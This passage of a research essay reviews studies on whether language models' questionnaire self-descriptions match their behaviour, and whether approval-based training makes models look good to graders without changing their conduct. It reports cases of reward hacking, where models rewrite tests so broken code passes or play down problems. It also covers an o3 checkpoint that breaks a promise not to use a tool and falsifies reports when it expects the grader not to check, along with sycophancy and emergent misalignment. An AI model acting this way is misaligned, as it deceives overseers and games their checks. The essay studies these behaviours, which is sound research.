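*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) treats a language model as more like a population than one person, since it learned from the writing of countless people. The researchers collected about 400 sets of answers to the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire from each of three OpenAI models, varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They also had 365 people answer the questionnaire.

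The standard six-factor model fitted people's answers only moderately well, and it did not work for the language models. For GPT-3.5, the analysis produced correlations greater than 1, which are impossible. For GPT-4, the program found no solution. A newer version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, so the researchers could not run the analysis. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the traits the questionnaire measures in people may not exist in these models. But the result may partly reflect their decision to treat repeated answers from one model as separate respondents, because those answers differ mainly by chance.

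Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave six base models and their instruction-tuned versions a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire. In the tuned models, higher self-control scores went with higher scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower scores for neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably related to self-control.

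We would expect this if instruction tuning created or strengthened an evaluative factor, but Han and colleagues did not test for one. They also combined 27 runs of each model with different prompts and temperatures, so the relationships could come from differences between the models or between runs of the same model.

### Factors across different models

The clearest evidence of a general factor comes from treating each model as one respondent. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and anxiety. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance, and the second explained 12.0 percent. A first component that large would result if every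 pair of questionnaire scores correlated at about 0.46, ignoring sign.

To interpret the component, three people rated 289 of the items on six properties, including how desirable it would be to agree with them and how much they described inner experience. Models at one end of the component agreed more with desirable statements and less with statements about feelings and bodily sensations. Each property was still related to the component after controlling for the other, but desirability was more strongly related. Scores on a questionnaire designed to detect socially desirable responding had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the component.

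The component therefore partly resembles the evaluative factor that Anglim and colleagues found in people. But it also reflects whether a model answers as though it had a body and feelings, which doesn't distinguish one job applicant from another. The six properties together explained only 22 percent of the differences in how strongly items related to the component, so much of its meaning remains unclear.

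A habit of agreeing with statements may explain part of it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, studied this habit in 56 instruction-tuned models and 20,993 people, using a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. People who agree more with items such as "I worry about things" usually agree less with items such as "I keep my cool", but models that agreed more with the first kind of item also tended to agree more with the second.

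Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a bias towards one end of the scale and random error. A stronger trait raises answers to items that describe it and lowers answers to items that describe its opposite, while the bias moves both in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between respondents' average answers to the two kinds of item, the bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ) / 2 of the lasting differences between respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, so the shares were 9 and 84 percent. Across the five traits, the bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the lasting differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of those between models.

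Faking, by contrast, moves answers to normally worded and reverse-worded items in opposite directions, so this analysis counts it as part of the trait. But the bias can make a model look as if it has a consistent personality if most items on a test are worded in the same direction. The average correlation between the models' answers was 0.61 on tests with few or no reverse-worded items and close to zero on balanced tests.

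The analysis doesn't contradict Salecha and colleagues, because a tendency to give flattering answers would not create differences between the models if they all shared it equally. Meyer and colleagues also started a new conversation for every item, which makes the test harder to recognise. Most of their models were small, and five gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models had less bias, though still more than the average person, and they are too few to show how such models differ from one another.

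In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote new items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Responsiveness was a broad "good assistant" factor that included items from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour Contreras had written items about.

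Responsiveness looks like a chatbot's version of the ideal employee, but the answers did not merge into a single dimension, because guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, was almost unrelated to the other four factors. The factors stayed much the same when Contreras split the runs in half. Both halves came from the same 25 models, though, so a different group might produce different factors.

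### Factors across personas

Researchers who want to replace human survey participants often ask one model to answer as many different people, but its answers can be too consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that in a test of 37 models on 68 items, scales that were distinct in people's answers merged into a single dimension. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model takes one general direction from a persona and applies it to every item.

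*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that output a probability for each possible answer. In most of these samples, the items correlated about as strongly as they did among people, but the correlations mainly reflected one general dimension rather than the separate scales. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions also correlated too strongly.

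Other simulations have produced several separate factors. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), simulated people's ratings on personality adjectives formed five factors, including introversion, assertiveness and dishonesty, the largest of which explained less than 5 percent of the variance. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes a study by de Winter and colleagues that found a clear factor structure in answers to a ten-item Big Five test, consistent with earlier research.

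The models, personas and questionnaires all differed, so it's hard to say why the results conflict. Even a strong general factor in such a simulation would be weak evidence about how a model presents itself. It would mainly show that the model exaggerates how much people's good qualities go together. A closer comparison with applicants would be to measure how the correlations between traits change when the same personas try to make a good impression.

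### Do models act as they describe themselves?

Han and colleagues also tested whether questionnaire answers predict what models do. Twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed four tasks:

- To measure risk-taking, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards earned points and others lost them.
- To measure social bias, it matched names associated with different groups to good or bad words.
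- To measure honesty, it answered factual questions and said how confident it was, then rated its confidence again. Half the questions included invented things.
- To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

The researchers used studies of people to predict how each trait should relate to each task. For example, people with more self-control usually take fewer risks. Only about 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, matched the expected direction 82 percent of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

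Chance alone would make only about 5 percent of the relationships significant, so these figures don't show that the answers were unrelated to behaviour. The answers may predict something about a model's behaviour without following the human pattern. Research on people mostly compares different people, but Han and colleagues calculated the results for each model from repeated runs of that model. They therefore tested whether a model behaved differently on runs when it described itself differently. A model that always describes itself as cautious and always acts cautiously would show no relationship in this test.

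Their experiment with personas avoids this problem because it changes how a model describes itself. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, they described themselves as much more agreeable, but in most versions of the experiment they did not become clearly more sycophantic. When told to have more self-control, the models described themselves that way but did not reliably take fewer risks. However, an agreeable persona need not give in to a user on a moral question, so what the first result shows depends partly on whether sycophancy is a fair test of agreeableness.

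Personas do affect other kinds of behaviour. Contreras cites a study by Serapio-García and colleagues of 18 models, in which personas changed the models' later writing in the expected ways. A persona may affect a model's writing style more than its choices in a card game.

A more basic objection is that some items in human questionnaires may also not apply to models. Meyer and colleagues give the example of "I like to go to parties", which assumes a body and a social life. If such items mean nothing for a model, its answers might not predict its behaviour even if it could describe that behaviour accurately.

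Contreras's items address this objection because they are about things chatbots do. To compare the answers with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses from the 25 models to 20 everyday requests. Three language models rated all 2,500, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five qualities as the questionnaire.

| Quality | Self-description and people's ratings | People's ratings and models' ratings |
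|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

On average, the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to how people rated their behaviour. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, students' self-descriptions correlated at 0.45 with other people's ratings even when the students were posing as applicants. The comparison is rough because Contreras's raters saw only about a dozen responses from each model. But even after correcting for the unreliability of the ratings, the correlations for every quality except verbosity were between −0.18 and 0.26.

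Guardedness is the most informative case because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, though with only 25 models its correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance. Models that called themselves wordy also wrote barely more words than the others (a correlation of 0.12).

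The self-descriptions also depended on the type of question. Contreras included items that asked a model what it would do in a particular situation, and the models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the ordinary ones. The poor match with behaviour may therefore come partly from the rating scale, which could lead models to answer like a typical survey participant.

For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with other language models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). The difference was barely statistically significant, but it remained when Contreras controlled for response length and formatting. A developer who checked the "good assistant" answers only against another model's ratings could therefore conclude that they were fairly accurate, even though people who read the same models' responses would mostly disagree.

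## Can training for approval make a model consistent in words but not in conduct?

In Contreras's comparison, models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to how people rated their responses. Training could produce this gap if it rewards models for making a good impression, because that may improve the impression more than the behaviour behind it.

### How approval-based training works

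In approval-based training, a model answers a prompt several times and a grader scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Developers repeat this with new prompts until the model usually produces answers that score well.

A person can grade the answers, but people are slow, so developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions as scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and coding, a program can often do the scoring by checking the final answer or running tests on the code, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A pleasant tone doesn't affect the program's scores, but it too scores only what it checks, so a model can get full marks by rewriting the tests so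 that broken code passes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is an early study of this problem, in which models answered questions and wrote programs. After training with an imperfect reward, the models could persuade human evaluators even when wrong. The researchers then tried a perfect reward, which counted only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models got more right, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the reward no longer encouraged the models to write convincing explanations, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

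Training can therefore make a model seem more correct without making it more correct, and the reverse. But the study looks at only one quality, correctness, so it doesn't show that training for approval links several qualities together.

### The argument from applicants to models

The research on applicants suggests an argument that approval-based training could produce something like an ideal-employee factor:

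1. Graders can reward only what they see.
2. They like several qualities at once, such as honesty, warmth and care, so a single score bears on many traits.
3. Instead of strengthening each quality separately, training may strengthen one general tendency to look good.
4. A model with this tendency will show all the qualities together whenever something suggests that a grader is present.
5. When nothing does, or when the grader can't see what the model is doing, the qualities need not appear.

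The claims about graders also hold in hiring. Employers can rarely check answers to a personality test, and they seem to want similar qualities for most jobs.

Evidence is mixed on whether wanting to impress creates one general tendency. The first component became stronger when students in MacCann's study imagined applying for a job, but it was no stronger among real applicants in Anglim and colleagues' study than in the comparison group. People also exaggerate some traits more than others to suit the job.

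Applicants describe themselves more favourably than they do when no job is at stake. Their answers as applicants still predict their behaviour at work, only somewhat less well than honest answers do. The research on applicants therefore gives little reason to expect self-presentation to be completely unrelated to conduct.

None of this research involves training. An applicant usually learns only whether they got the job, whereas a model receives a score for each answer and changes a little every time. If models acquire a general tendency to look good, it must come from how those changes add up.

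### Traits that spread along with the reward

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward if the trait is common in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with an equation that Price published in 1970 to explain how traits spread under natural selection. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the model's average level of the trait, T, is then

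ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance here is across different answers from one model, not across people. The equation is exact if the same answer always gets the same trait score. If researchers instead measure the trait from activity inside the model, the equation needs a second term, because an update can change that activity even when the text stays the same.

For example, suppose a model sounds confident in half of its answers. The grader rewards only correct answers, but 70 percent of the confident answers are correct, compared with 50 percent of the hesitant ones. One training step makes every correct answer 10 percent more likely and every wrong answer 15 percent less likely. The share of confident answers rises from 50 to 51.25 percent, although the grader did not reward confidence itself. If confident answers remain more likely to be correct, thousands of steps can turn this small change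 into a large one.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 8,192 possible answers, where they could calculate everything exactly. A trait that tended to go with good answers became more common, and one that tended to go with bad answers became rarer. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned someone's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Across versions of the experiment, the suggestion was correct between 10 and 90 percent of the time.

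To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when that answer had been suggested. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The equation closely predicted the change.

However, the experiment rewarded deference, though the researchers had not meant it to. The questions had four options, so a model that can't do the arithmetic is right 25 percent of the time if it guesses and at least 50 percent of the time if it follows these suggestions. The same could happen in ordinary training if users are usually right and graders reward correct answers.

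If graders tend to prefer answers that are warm, confident and well organised, training on one approval score can raise all three qualities. This can happen without a general tendency to look good, since each quality could spread separately.

### Where models differ from applicants

An applicant's character is the same before and after the test, so it makes sense to ask what lies behind the answers. But training changes the model itself. If graders repeatedly reward honest answers, training may simply produce an honest model. That model would be more like an employee who has become more careful after years of feedback than an applicant who fakes a test.

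But training may change behaviour only in situations like the ones it covers. A model that answers honestly everywhere can earn the same scores as one that does so only where a grader is likely to check, so the scores don't favour the first over the second. The objection therefore shows only that approval-based training need not produce a gap between words and conduct.

Another difference is that a model's answers are part of its conduct. A chatbot's kind reply to someone in distress is considerate behaviour, whereas ticking "I am considerate" on a form is not. For a model that only holds conversations, the distinction between words and conduct nearly disappears. It still matters when a model edits files, runs commands or makes claims that the reader can't check, such as having tested a piece of code. For models, a better distinction is between what graders can assess and what they can't.

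The third difficulty is statistical. Training that pushes every model equally hard towards good answers will raise the average scores without raising the correlations between traits, as happens when all applicants fake by the same amount. Rewarding several qualities at once also does not make them correlate within one model's answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are kind, half are careful, and the two qualities are unrelated. If a training step makes answers with both qualities 20 percent more likely and answers with neither 20 percent less likely, each quality rises to 55 percent, but the correlation between them falls slightly, from 0 to −0.01.

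The qualities would become correlated if their strength depended on whether the model seemed to be facing a grader. Suppose each pair of qualities would otherwise correlate at 0.20 across a model's conversations, and signs of a grader in half the conversations raise every quality by one standard deviation. The correlation across all the conversations is then 0.36, the same as when half of all applicants fake by that amount. It may therefore be best to look for an equivalent of the ideal-employee factor by comparing situations rather than models.

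### When the grader and the developer want different things

Researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader's preferences. This differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of a model that is reward-seeking without hacking. The model sees that it could fake its test results, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and does the work properly. Someone who saw only the finished work could not tell this model from one that never considered cheating.

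Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what different parties wanted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. If both copies follow the grader, they should behave differently. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

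Højmark and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The training they studied used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

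| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on the documents' description of the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the model recalled that the leadership would regard a broken promise as a failure, but expected the grader to check only whether the tests passed. It made the promise and then used the tool.

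This is a clear gap between words and conduct. But when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time, so its conduct changed too. The results therefore fit a model that does what it expects the grader to reward, in words or actions, even when the developers want something else, rather than a model that learns only to sound good.

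To see whether this tendency was general, Højmark and colleagues used three coding choices with no moral significance, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 versions of each of four checkpoints and gave them 14 coding tests. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether its opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less over training. The results for the three choices were also highly correlated, as expected if one tendency affects them all. But the increase in siding with the grader was clear on only two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

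They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one of the coding choices, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 33 points for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention this kind of cheating, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

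These results may not generalise far. The increase over training comes from a single training run, and the grader in the documents was mostly an automatic code checker, not a person who approves of warm and honest answers. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty so much.

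In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not reproduce the result. This could mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result in a new model could reflect a poor setup.

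### When conduct changes as a whole

Other experiments support the opposite view, that training can change a model's conduct broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate insecure code. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles a general factor in reverse, since training one bad behaviour brings out many others.

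Later research has looked for the cause inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that bad training data strengthens internal features that correspond to undesirable characters. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can measure, strengthen or weaken. One feature, named the "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour particularly well. A little training on harmless data could reverse the change, even when the data was unrelated to good behaviour.

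*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned responses up to 62 percent of the time. Adjusting features in a misaligned model made it behave almost normally again. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

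These characters seem to exist before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal structure before training any misaligned model, so the structure is more likely to be a cause of misalignment than a by-product. This also bears on the objection that a model has no character apart from its training, because a model may have learned many characters from human writing, and later training may change which of them it usually portrays. If so, a model might portray one character for graders and another elsewhere.

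However, much of this research trains models to imitate bad examples, which is different from rewarding them for approval. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also found the effect with reinforcement learning. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone did not become broadly misaligned. It used its tricks in some contexts and sometimes found new ones, but its behaviour otherwise changed very little.

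The closest test of whether reward can improve conduct broadly comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations to test 15 good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas of life. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. In one, a user can't find a medical study that the model mentioned earlier, and a good answer has to withdraw the claim plainly.

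They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, while 3 tests showed a significant decline.

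In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. The next table shows four of them. Higher scores are better, and all the differences except that for general misalignment were significant.

| Test | Ordinary training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
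| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

The model improved most on the coding tasks, by 26.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 on the questions. If training improved words more than conduct, we might expect the largest gain on the questions and the smallest on the coding tasks. But the model had little room to improve on the questions, where it gained nearly three-quarters of the available points, compared with less than a third on the coding tasks. These figures don't show clearly whether words or conduct improved more, although they show that the effect was not limited to words.

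The results also depended on what the grader rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the original conversations from all the areas but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding the good traits improved seven of them. General helpfulness is closer to what ordinary approval measures, so this result suggests that broad approval doesn't automatically produce good conduct, though rewarding helpfulness did not make conduct significantly worse either.

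The improvement was fairly robust. A prompt encouraging bad medical guidance lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health tests by 0.25, but the new model's by only 0.12. Prompts encouraging careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the new model had not just become less responsive to prompts in general.

These results are hard to interpret mainly because a reward-seeking model could also do well on such tests if it recognised them and produced what the graders wanted. Højmark and colleagues make this point about alignment tests in general. The health experiment makes it unlikely that the model was narrowly imitating its training examples, but doesn't rule out that it had learned a general skill at working out what a grader considers good.

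Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a common factor by comparing OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.11. The first principal component explained 28 percent of the variance, compared with the 15 to 21 percent expected by chance alone. If 50 tests all correlated at 0.11, the first component would explain only about 13 percent. The 28 percent is therefore probably due in large part to clusters of similar tests and the small number of models.

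In Plisiecki and colleagues' study of 50 models, the first component explained 47 percent of the variance in questionnaire scores. Models' self-descriptions may therefore be more uniform than their behaviour, as the argument from applicants would predict. But the two studies used different models and different numbers of measures, and a tendency to agree with statements can make questionnaire answers look more consistent than they are.

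### Does varied training favour looking good?

Developers now train models on many kinds of tasks, which could make them more likely to learn a general strategy. The online essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose developers divide 10,000 training steps evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 10. A strategy that works on every kind, such as finding out what the grader wants and providing it, can get all 10,000 steps in either case.

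*Physics of RL* supports its hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model in which reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end, given enough variety. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could plausibly produce reward-seeking because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning. But the same argument applies to several related goals, so training might produce one of those instead. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test these arguments on real models.

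Variety alone doesn't favour looking good over being good, because honesty can also work on every kind of task if graders consistently reward it, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' conversations covered 12 areas of life. The outcome should depend more on how often graders make mistakes. Trying to please an accurate grader has no advantage over honesty, but it earns more reward when a grader accepts a false but convincing answer. If such mistakes occur in many kinds of training, variety will reinforce the strategy of pleasing the grader.

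Current models don't seem to follow any single strategy consistently. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists ways they routinely try to score well, including writing the expected test results into their code and playing down problems in their work. It calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly looks like the result of a motive to do well in training and tests.

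### What would separate the two explanations

Researchers could measure several good qualities in the same model, on matched tasks with and without signs of a grader. If the model has learned mainly to look good, the qualities should weaken together when the signs are absent, but if training has changed its conduct more deeply, they should change little. Telling the model that nobody is watching would not be enough, since it might treat the statement as part of a test. Højmark and colleagues' documents are one way to avoid this problem. Another, which they report Anthropic has used with Claude Fable 5, is to weaken the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

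An experiment could test this by varying what the grader sees. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. The first copy's grader would read only the final message, and the second's would read a full record of the model's actions. Researchers would then compare how the copies act on new tasks. If the first copy writes better reports but acts no better than before, training for approval has improved only its words. If its actions improve almost as much as the second copy's, rewarding good words has also changed its conduct.

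To look for an equivalent of the ideal-employee factor, researchers would need many training runs with different amounts of approval-based training, because runs with the same amount may differ too little to reveal one. They could measure each run's self-descriptions and behaviour on the same set of qualities. If training made models consistent in words but not in conduct, correlations between the qualities would rise in the self-descriptions but not in the measures of behaviour. If both rise, and each run's self-description also matches its behaviour, the factor reflects a real change in character.

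Researchers could also strengthen or weaken one of the persona features behind emergent misalignment and record how the model's questionnaire answers and actions change. If the feature controls both, self-description and conduct have a common cause inside the model. If changing it affects the answers but not how the model handles files or keeps promises, training can change what a model says about itself without changing much of its conduct.
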